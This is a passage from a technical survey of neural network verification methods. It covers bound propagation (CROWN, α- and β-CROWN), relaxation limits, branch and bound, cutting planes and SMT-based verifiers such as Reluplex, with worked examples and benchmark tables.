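This improves on the interval bound of 4 because the terms in x₂ cancel before the verifier chooses values for the inputs.

With more layers, the verifier has to bound the earlier neurons first, because the lines for each neuron depend on its l and u. Suppose the small network feeds a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(z₃) with z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the output is now w = h₃ − x₁. The upper bound on z₃ is x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. If both lower slopes are 1, the lower bound is z₁ + z₂ − 1 = 2x₁ − 1 ≥ −3. With l = −3 and u = 2, the upper line for the third neuron is h₃ ≤ 0.4(z₃ + 3). Passing this back through the first layer gives

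w ≤ 0.4(x₁ + 4) − x₁ = 1.6 − 0.6x₁ ≤ 2.2.

The true maximum of w is 1.

Two groups developed this method independently. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as DeepPoly, using techniques for analysing computer programs. The two are mathematically identical, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). Both also cover smooth activations such as tanh. Singh and colleagues combined DeepPoly with splitting the input set into parts, and produced the first proofs that a network is robust to image rotations, which a MILP can't encode directly.

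### Why it suits graphics processors

The backward pass consists almost entirely of matrix products. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices of a three-layer network, the coefficients of the final linear bound are

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices containing the slopes of the chosen lines. Another few products give the constant term. The last step is also simple. If every input lies within ε of x₀, the minimum of a linear function is its value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

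Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for this kind of arithmetic. A verifier can bound all 50 neurons in a layer of an ACAS Xu network at once by starting from a matrix with one row per neuron, and it can process many input sets in the same batch. Traditional LP solvers are harder to run in parallel. The simplex method, for example, moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, and each move depends on the one before.

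Zhang and colleagues could certify a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single CPU core. The computation time grows with the square of the number of layers, because the neurons in each layer require a separate backward pass to the input.

### Choosing the slopes

Every lower slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others. If both neurons of the small network have slope a, then

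y ≥ a·z₁ + a·z₂ = 2a·x₁ ≥ −2a.

Slopes of 1 give y ≥ −2, and slopes of 0 give the true minimum, y ≥ 0. Slopes of 1 are better if x₁ is limited to [0.5, 1]. Both neurons are still unstable, but slopes of 0 give only y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 give y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1, which matches the true minimum, 1.

Early tools fixed the slopes by a rule. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, made the lower line parallel to the upper one, so a = u/(u − l). In the small network this slope is ½ and gives y ≥ −1. CROWN and DeepPoly instead choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines, which is 1 if u is larger than −l and 0 if it is smaller. This flexibility let Zhang and colleagues certify perturbations up to 26% larger than with Fast-Lin. But the rule sets each slope from that neuron's bounds alone, regardless of the property being verified.

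In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the slopes as variables to optimise. Their method, now called α-CROWN, starts from slopes chosen by a rule and computes how the final bound changes with each one. This is the same gradient calculation that trains networks, applied to the slopes instead of the weights. For a lower bound, the method adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, resetting any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. In the small network, −2a increases as a falls, so the slopes move towards 0. The bound is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time.

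α-CROWN can produce a tighter bound than an LP solver, even though gradient ascent may miss the best slopes. The reason is that an LP keeps l and u fixed. With l = −3 for the third neuron of the larger example, the LP maximum of w is 2.2, the same as the backward bound. If the verifier changes the first-layer slopes from 1 to 0, the lower bound on z₃ rises from −3 to −1. The third neuron's upper line becomes h₃ ≤ ⅔(z₃ + 1), and

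w ≤ ⅔(x₁ + 2) − x₁ ≤ 1.67.

(Interval arithmetic would also find l = −1 here, but no simple rule gives the best bounds for every neuron.) An LP can't make the same improvement, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear. The verifier can build a new LP with the improved l and u, but when Xu and colleagues did this on a test problem, the new LP's bound was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

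Computing a bound this way can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving an LP. Xu and colleagues built a complete verifier that uses α-CROWN in branch and bound, and compared it with BaBSR, a verifier by Bunel and colleagues that solves LPs and chooses neurons to split by the same basic rule. On the easiest set of CIFAR-10 problems, BaBSR averaged 585 cases and 522 seconds, while the new verifier averaged 2,589 cases but only 12 seconds. Each case took about 0.9 seconds with LPs and 0.005 seconds with α-CROWN, partly because the GPU processed hundreds of cases together. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, still optimises its bounds by gradient ascent.

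### The same bounds from LP duality

Wong and Kolter arrived at the same kind of calculation from LP duality. Every LP has a dual problem, whose solutions assign a multiplier to each original constraint so that the constraints combine into a bound on the objective. The multipliers for inequalities can't be negative. For the small network, adding h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1, h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 and x₁ ≤ 1, each with multiplier 1, gives y ≤ 3. Any valid combination gives a correct bound, even if it isn't the tightest one.

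Choosing a neuron's lower slope a also means choosing multipliers. Multiplying h ≥ z by a and h ≥ 0 by 1 − a, then adding the results, gives h ≥ a·z. Both multipliers are non-negative exactly when a is between 0 and 1. Outside this range, the bound can be false. For example, if a = 1.5 and z = 2, the bound would require h to be at least 3, but h is 2.

Wong and Kolter prove that the dual of the relaxed problem has the form of a network run backwards, much like the one that computes gradients during training, with one free number a between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. If l and u stay fixed, the best values of a give the same bound as solving the LP. Wong and Kolter used a = u/(u − l) throughout instead of searching for the best values. Each bound then took one backward pass, which was fast enough to use during training.

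On a digit classifier with ε = 0.1, the usefulness of their bound depended heavily on how the network was trained. For an ordinary network, an attack caused errors on 81.68% of the test images, and the bound certified none of them. When they trained the network to minimise the bound itself, the attack caused errors on 4.11% of the images, and the bound proved that no attack within ε could raise the error rate above 5.82%. The error on unaltered images rose from 1.07% to 1.80%.

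### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many such methods, each with its own lines or its own dual problem. Salman and colleagues showed that most of them belong to one family. A method in this family computes bounds l and u for each neuron separately. It then replaces each activation function with a convex region that depends only on that neuron's z, and bounds the network's output using this relaxation, either directly or through its dual.

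For ReLU networks, the best possible method in this family uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron and solves an LP exactly for each bound l and u and for the output. Salman and colleagues call the resulting bound the convex relaxation barrier.

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues had proposed skipping the relaxation and taking a dual of the original, non-convex problem, which turns each network equation into a penalty in the objective. Salman and colleagues prove that this dual gives exactly the same bound as the best relaxation, although it looks stronger because it never replaces the ReLU with a triangle. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows.

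For the small network, l and u are already exact, so the barrier is 3 and no method in the family can prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting into cases. α-CROWN, which also belongs to the family, can outperform an LP with loose values of l and u, but not an LP with the best values the family can provide.

To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed it for several networks. This requires two LPs for every hidden neuron on every image, so they used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify. The exact solver is MIPVerify with a one-hour limit, and the last two columns are upper bounds.

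| Training | ε | Exact solver | Barrier | Wong and Kolter's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

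The ordinary network has a robust error of at most 13.48%, but no method in the family can show that the error is below 26.41%. Solving all the LPs removes less than half of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the exact solver's result. The barrier matters much less for the networks trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, because that training makes them easy to verify with a relaxation.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest ε that each method could certify around individual images. On digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which an attack succeeded. The test covered only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may come from the attack missing smaller perturbations. But together with the exact results, the gap suggests that better lines or a faster LP solver would not be enough for networks trained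 without verification in mind.

### Relaxations outside the family

A relaxation can get past the barrier by depending on a neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum z. Anderson and colleagues' inequalities do this, and in the small network they gave y ≤ 2 without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses such a relaxation in a fast propagation algorithm, which outperformed the strongest method the barrier allows on a standard set of networks.

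Multi-neuron relaxations treat several neurons in a layer together, which helps only if the verifier has constraints relating their pre-activations. If it has only the separate bounds −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2, the tightest joint relaxation is the same as applying the triangle relaxation to each neuron separately. But z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so (z₁, z₂) must lie in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The convex hull of the two neurons' outputs over this diamond satisfies h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which gives the exact answer.

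The drawback is that a group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of states, and the verifier has to enclose all of them in one convex shape. It also has to select which neurons to group, since a layer of 50 neurons has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. k-ReLU, the first relaxation of this type, therefore handles only a limited number of unstable neurons at a time.

Semidefinite programming is another way past the barrier. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the ReLU with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the quadratic equation h² = h·z, which allows only h = 0 or h = z. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite. This ensures that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when written in terms of the new variables, is never negative.

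The small network shows how this can help. Let s₁ = h₁ − z₁/2 and s₂ = h₂ − z₂/2. The quadratic equations give s₁² = z₁²/4 and s₂² = z₂²/4, and therefore

s₁² + s₂² = (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2, so y = s₁ + s₂ + x₁ is at most √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41. Every step of this argument holds in the semidefinite relaxation, which therefore proves y ≤ 2.5, while the triangle relaxation does not.

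| Relaxation | Upper bound on y |
| --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 4 |
| Triangles, or backward propagation | 3 |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 |
| Inequalities on each neuron's own inputs | 2 |
| Both neurons together | 2 |

The matrix makes semidefinite programs computationally demanding. An ACAS Xu network has 305 inputs and hidden neurons, which give about 47,000 distinct matrix entries. The digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that MIPVerify handled in seconds would have almost 16 million. In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues developed a version that needs less memory. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle gives a tighter relaxation than the semidefinite approach when a layer has only one neuron, and they didn't see how to extend the semidefinite approach to activations other than ReLU.

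### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Different ReLU networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation can be more accurate for some of them than for others. Baader and colleagues ask whether a given piecewise-linear function can be written as a network for which a relaxation gives exact bounds over every input box. The following table gives their results for functions of one input. The first column covers functions that only rise or only fall, and the second covers functions whose slope never decreases, such as |x|.

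| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | Any piecewise-linear function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly or triangles | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation is inexact for some very simple functions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for this function avoids this imprecision. The exact maximum is easy to find without the relaxation, since the function is largest when both inputs are.

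This result rules out exact bounds, but the bounds can still be close. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that error. Such a network may be hard to construct, however, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would find it.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that multi-neuron relaxations can bound the maximum function exactly. Let c be the output of the ReLU in the formula above. A relaxation that considers c together with x₂ includes the constraint c ≤ 1 − x₂, so the maximum, x₂ + c, is at most 1. k-ReLU would omit this constraint because it groups only unstable neurons, and x₂ reaches the output through a stable neuron.

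Mao and colleagues also prove a limit on multi-neuron relaxations. In their example, a ReLU layer has two outputs, v₁ and v₂, which can equal (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore can't give a lower bound above 0, even if it treats all the neurons in each layer together. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

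Relaxing several layers together doesn't solve the problem in general. If a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can construct a network that it can't bound exactly. They add layers that pass their values on unchanged until the two important parts of the network are too far apart to be relaxed together. They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, but constructing that version requires knowing the exact bounds in advance, so the result can't be used to find them.

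These theorems concern the worst case, and a relaxation alone can still prove many properties of trained networks. It can't be a complete verifier, though, so Mao and colleagues recommend using relaxations inside a method that also splits the problem into cases.

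## Splitting into cases: branch and bound and SMT solvers

A relaxation alone gives y ≤ 3 for the small network, which doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound proves the tighter bound by splitting the problem into cases and relaxing each case separately. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they choose the splits and how they bound each case.

### The search tree

The search starts with the whole problem, where the bound is 3. The verifier then picks an unstable neuron and makes two cases, one with the neuron inactive (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) and one with it active (z ≥ 0 and h = z). In each case, that neuron no longer needs a triangle.

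| Case | Bound before choosing x₁ and x₂ | Upper bound on y | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole problem | (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) | 3 | split neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | z₂/2 + 1 | 2 | settled |
| Neuron 1 active | z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 | 3 | split neuron 2 |
| Both active | z₁ + z₂ | 2 | settled |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | z₁ | 2 | settled |

With neuron 1 active, the bound is still 3 because neuron 2 is relaxed to its triangle. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, neuron 2's pre-activation is 0, but the triangle allows an output of 1. Splitting neuron 2 removes this error. The three settled cases cover the whole input square, so y ≤ 2.5 holds everywhere.

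The full table of neuron states had four rows, but the search needed only three cases because the bound settled "neuron 1 inactive" without splitting on neuron 2. The reduction can be much larger in bigger networks. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, settling a case after ten splits covers 2²⁹⁰ combinations.

The same search can disprove a property, such as y ≤ 1.9. The relaxed solution at the root includes the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and running the network on that input gives y = 2, which is a counterexample. In a deeper network, the input from the relaxed solution often isn't a counterexample, so the search continues. Once every neuron in a case has a fixed state, the relaxation is exact, so its optimum either proves the property for that case or gives a counterexample.

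Bunel and colleagues describe any such search by three choices: which case to examine next, how to split it and how to bound the results. In a basic search, the order of cases matters only if the property is false, because the verifier can find a counterexample sooner with a good order. To prove a true property, it must settle every case, in any order. Their tool starts with the case with the worst bound.

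### Splitting neurons or splitting inputs

A verifier can also split the input box. In the small network, it might cut the range of x₁ in half. For x₁ between −1 and 0, both pre-activations range from −2 to 1, and the triangles give y ≤ 1.33. For x₁ between 0 and 1, they range from −1 to 2, and the bound is 2.67, which is too high. Splitting this half at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof, again with three settled cases.

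Input splitting works here because the property holds with a margin of 0.5, but it can never prove y ≤ 2, which holds with no margin. However small the boxes get, one of them contains the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. Neuron 2 is unstable in that box, because its pre-activation is 0 at the corner and takes both signs nearby, so the bound stays slightly above 2. Neuron splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases as before.

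Input splitting is useful mainly because a smaller box narrows the ranges of many neurons at once and may make some of them stable. Each case is also still a box, so fast bounding methods work on it without changes. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, and neuron splitting suits image classifiers. PyRAT, a set-propagation tool that came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues. CORA, another entrant, splits both at the same time.

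The type of split doesn't always make much difference, though. When Bunel and colleagues compared splitting inputs with splitting neurons on ACAS Xu, always halving the widest input was only slightly better than splitting neurons. Choosing which input to split more carefully gave a larger gain.

### β-CROWN: using the split constraint

Splitting a neuron adds a constraint, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, that cuts across the input box at an angle. An LP solver can use this constraint directly, but ordinary backward bound propagation can't, because its last step chooses a value for each input separately. Many problems can't be verified without these constraints, although the small network could be.

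Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the constraint in the bound by means of a multiplier, β. For example, the maximum of 2x₁ + x₂ over the square is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Suppose a split adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which excludes that point. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) from the objective can't lower it at any input that satisfies the constraint, so

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ ≤ |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

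With β = 0 the bound is still 3. With β = 0.5 it falls to 2, and any β from 1 to 2 gives 1, which is the true maximum (at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1). Larger values loosen the bound again, but it is always valid.

In a network, each split neuron has its own multiplier. When the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer, it adds the multiplier to the coefficient of the neuron's pre-activation or subtracts it, depending on which side of the split the case covers. β-CROWN uses the same gradient ascent to adjust the multipliers and α-CROWN's slopes together. Wang and colleagues prove that, if l and u stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as an LP with the split constraints.

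The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x₁ is limited to [0.1, 1] and the verifier looks at the case where both neurons of the small network are inactive. Their pre-activations add up to 2x₁, which is at least 0.2, so they can't both be negative. Here y = 0, and giving both constraints the same multiplier yields

y ≤ −β(z₁ + z₂) = −2βx₁ ≤ −0.2β.

Raising β lowers this bound without limit, which is possible only if the case is empty. Wang and colleagues point out that plain CROWN with branch and bound isn't complete, because without the multipliers the verifier might never rule out an empty case.

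Splitting with these fast bounds can verify more inputs than a much tighter relaxation without splitting. On a convolutional digit classifier with ε = 0.3, a semidefinite method proved 43.4% of 200 test images robust and took more than 20 hours per image. PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron relaxations, proved 44.5% in an average of 136 seconds. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds, and attacks showed that at most 76.5% were robust.

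### Choosing the next split

Splitting on a neuron that hardly affects the output can double the remaining work, because both cases have almost the same bound as before. The small network's neurons are symmetric, so it doesn't matter which the verifier splits first, but the choice of input does matter. If the verifier halves the range of x₂ first, both halves have a bound of 2.67 and need another split, so the proof takes four cases instead of three.

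The most reliable way to choose a split is to try every possible one, bound the resulting cases and keep the split with the best bounds. BaBSB, the best verifier in Bunel and colleagues' study, does this for input splits, using Wong and Kolter's fast bounds to compare them. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, this produced about a tenth as many cases as always halving the input with the widest range.

An image classifier can have thousands of unstable neurons, which is too many to test a split on each one. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing which neuron to split, uses a simple formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, computes the actual bounds for those splits and picks the best. A third approach trains a graph neural network to choose the neuron. The verifier remains sound because a bad choice only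 slows verification.

Wang and colleagues compared these rules on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. The table gives averages per property.

| Bounding method | Splitting rule | Cases | Time | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LP solver | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 seconds | 36% |
| LP solver | trained network | 565 | 1,795 seconds | 33% |
| α-CROWN (Xu and colleagues) | BaBSR-style | 119,523 | 695 seconds | 17% |
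| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 seconds | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 208,018 | 118 seconds | 3% |

With the same bounds, FSB needed fewer than half as many cases as BaBSR and took about half as long. The benefit depends on the network being verified. On a deeper one, the trained network cut the LP verifier's timeouts from 39% to 4%.

The LP verifiers examined far fewer cases but were much slower, so comparing the number of cases is fair only between verifiers that bound each case in the same way. Timeouts also distort the comparison, because a fast verifier can examine a very large number of cases in an hour and still fail.

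### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that tightens the relaxation without removing any solution in which every binary variable is 0 or 1. The inequalities from Anderson and colleagues are cuts for single neurons. General MILP solvers also find cuts that link neurons in several layers, but β-CROWN could not use these, partly because they contain the binary variables d, which its relaxation leaves out.

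*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for each split, and accepts cuts on any variables in any layers. The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, with its own branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU works through the cases, so the verifier never has to wait for it. Each cut is valid for the original problem, and therefore in every case. Because the cuts improve over time, GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest cases and leaves the hard ones until better cuts are available.

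On the 100 properties in the table above, GCP-CROWN reduced the average number of cases from 208,018 to 2,581 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4, with no timeouts. Gains this large depend on the MILP solver finding good cuts quickly. On large networks, it may not find any before the time limit.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proved safe. Once a case is proved safe, no counterexample can have that combination of neuron states. For example, proving the case "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive" safe gives the cut d₁ − d₂ ≤ 0, which excludes only the combination d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0. Unlike ordinary cuts, this one removes real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour already shown to be safe.

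Such a cut doesn't help in the rest of the same search tree, because every other case already differs from the settled one in the state of at least one split neuron and so satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons from the cut. In the small network, if neuron 2 is inactive, then y = h₁ ≤ 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 whatever the state of neuron 1. The cut becomes d₂ ≥ 1, which excludes twice as many combinations. In a larger tree, it could help in branches that have not split neuron 2.

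BICCOS uses how much each split improved the bound to decide which neurons to drop. It keeps neurons with positive multipliers, removes some of the least useful others and computes the bound again. If the bound still settles the case, BICCOS attempts to remove more. It also begins with several small search trees that split different neurons, because a cut from one tree can settle cases in another. It then continues with only one tree. It explores cases with few splits first because they give more general cuts, so the order of the search now matters even for true properties.

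The improvement is smaller than GCP-CROWN's on small networks, but it extends to networks for which the MILP solver's cuts don't help. Of 200 properties of CIFAR-100 classifiers, which sort small photographs into 100 classes, β-CROWN proved 119 with or without CPLEX's cuts, and BICCOS proved 125. Attacks had found no counterexample to 168 of the 200, so 43 were still neither proved nor refuted.

### Clip-and-Verify

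Recomputing l and u for every case is slow, so most verifiers keep the bounds from the first pass. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates them faster by reusing linear bounds that the verifier has already computed.

The simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. At the root of the small network's tree, the verifier knows that y ≤ x₁ + 2. A counterexample needs y > 2.5, so it must have x₁ > 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the part that remains, both pre-activations range from −0.5 to 2, and the new triangles give

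y ≤ 0.8(z₁ + z₂ + 1) = 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without any splitting.

Relaxed clipping doesn't help if the constraint cuts across the box diagonally. For example, the smallest box that contains every point of the square with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is the whole square. Complete clipping instead applies the constraint to each hidden neuron's bound through a multiplier, as in the β-CROWN example. With one constraint, it finds the best multiplier exactly. The bound |2 − β| + |1 − β| changes slope only where a coefficient is zero, at β = 1 and β = 2, so checking those values and β = 0 is enough. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi's LP solver took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

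The table shows the number of cases and the total time for three sets of problems with few inputs. The networks in the last row replace components of computer systems, such as database indexes.

| Problems | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of controllers | 142.3 million, 115 seconds | 66.4 million, 98 seconds | 5.3 million, 84 seconds |
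| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 seconds | 2.6 million, 150 seconds | 1.5 million, 169 seconds |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 seconds | 2.3 million, 1,166 seconds | 2.1 million, 2,846 seconds |

The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so different hardware may explain part of the speed-up. The two versions of clipping are easier to compare. Complete clipping always leaves fewer cases, but each case takes longer. On the controllers, it removed 96% of the original cases and was the fastest option. On the computer systems, it removed only slightly more cases than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long.

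Complete clipping is most useful on very hard problems. For one controller of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN couldn't finish a stability proof in three days, either without clipping or with only relaxed clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in 29 hours.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

With a simple SMT encoding, the solver has to try combinations of neuron states one after another. Katz and colleagues found this practical only for very small networks, and earlier tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to postpone choosing neuron states for as long as possible.

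Reluplex represents each neuron as two variables, z and h, and looks for values that form a counterexample. It uses the simplex method to satisfy the linear constraints, temporarily letting h differ from max(0, z). It then repairs one violated ReLU by changing z or h, which may break a linear constraint, and runs simplex again.

The following run is based on an example by Bunel and colleagues. The property to verify is that the small network's output y stays below 1.5, so Reluplex searches for an input that gives y ≥ 1.5.

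| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| Fix the linear constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h₁ should be 0 |
| Repair neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | z₁ should be x₁ + x₂ |
| Fix the linear constraints | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | nothing |

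The last row is a genuine counterexample, and Reluplex found it without splitting any neurons.

Reluplex can also keep making repairs without reaching an answer. If the property is y ≤ 2.5, there is no counterexample, but the linear constraints alone still have solutions, so there is always something to repair. When Reluplex has repaired the same neuron too many times, it splits that neuron into an active and an inactive case. On the small network, this would produce the same three cases as the search tree, and simplex can show that each is impossible.

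Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs in their experiments, which made the search much smaller. That was enough to verify the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any network earlier methods had verified.

Later in 2017, Bunel and colleagues tested Reluplex on 188 ACAS Xu properties with a limit of two hours each. Reluplex solved 79.26% of them, more than any other existing method. Their own method, BaBSB, solved 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate about 100 times faster. One reason is that Reluplex used a looser relaxation. For an unstable neuron, it required only that h be at least 0, at least z and at most u. This allows the neuron to output u even when z is negative, while the triangle relaxation excludes this. Researchers still use the Reluplex approach, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional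 networks.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also starts from the simplex method and delays splitting. In the 2024 competition, it proved 134 ACAS Xu properties, four fewer than α,β-CROWN, but it proved none on two sets of large image classifiers. It did not take part in 2026.

NeuralSAT uses more techniques from modern logic solvers. Its developers write in Ladner and colleagues that it uses conflict-driven clause learning, in which a solver records a rule each time a combination of choices fails. Suppose NeuralSAT shows that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. It can then record the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 3 is active". If it later makes neuron 3 inactive in another part of the search, the clause forces neuron 1 to be active without any new bound computation.

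A learned clause resembles a BICCOS cut. Written as an inequality, the clause above is d₁ + d₃ ≥ 1. A clause has no effect until the solver has fixed one of the two neurons, whereas a cut also tightens the relaxation before that, for example by ruling out a relaxed solution with d₁ = d₃ = 0.3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier could turn the clauses an SMT solver learns into cuts.

### One framework for all of them

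Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. Zhang and colleagues point out that general MILP solvers also use branch and bound, splitting on the binary variables d.

| Verifier | What it splits | How it bounds a case | How it looks for counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | neurons it has repaired too often | LP with a loose relaxation | repairs violated ReLUs |
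| Planet | neurons, with no order of priority | LP with triangles | waits until every neuron has a state |
| MILP solver | binary variables | LP with cuts | general search heuristics |
| BaBSB | the input with the best fast bounds | LP with triangles, rebuilt for each case | tries random inputs |
| β-CROWN | neurons chosen by BaBSR or FSB | backward bounds with multipliers | checks cases with no neurons left to split |

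Like Lomuscio and Maganti's version of the MILP, Reluplex rules out a case by showing that it has no solution instead of computing a bound.

This view lets developers combine parts from different tools. BaBSB took its relaxation from Planet and its splitting rule from Wong and Kolter's work on training. Bunel and colleagues could also replace one part at a time to see which mattered, as they did when testing splitting rules and recomputed bounds.

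### When a general MILP solver is still the better choice

Specialised verifiers are usually faster, but a general MILP solver can be better on small networks and on some hard problems. Zhang and colleagues found properties on which the leading verifiers ran out of time but a MILP solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without any splitting. They attribute the MILP solver's success to its cutting planes.

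They measured this by giving Gurobi the exact encoding with tight values of l and u from α-CROWN. On the small CIFAR-10 network from the earlier comparison, Gurobi needed 8,523 cases on average, compared with 208,018 for β-CROWN. Both left 3% of the properties unsolved, but β-CROWN was faster, averaging 118 seconds compared with 336 for Gurobi. On a wider network, Gurobi solved every property, while β-CROWN timed out on 2%.

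The advantage disappears as networks grow, because each LP takes longer. On a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, Gurobi proved only 27% of the images robust, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN.

The case for using a MILP solver is clearest for small fully connected networks. Three of the eight scored benchmarks in the 2021 competition consisted of such networks, and Zhang and colleagues note that MILP solvers can handle them directly. Even when testing β-CROWN, Wang and colleagues used a MILP solver on small networks, spending up to 80% of the time limit tightening the bounds of hidden neurons before starting the search.

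Results like these help explain why α,β-CROWN still switches to a MILP for some smaller networks. Bright, a newer entrant in the 2026 competition, can make this switch for individual cases. It starts with fast bounds on a graphics processor and can then pass a case to a MILP solver if the case meets conditions the user sets.

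## Numerical errors, verifier bugs and checkable proofs

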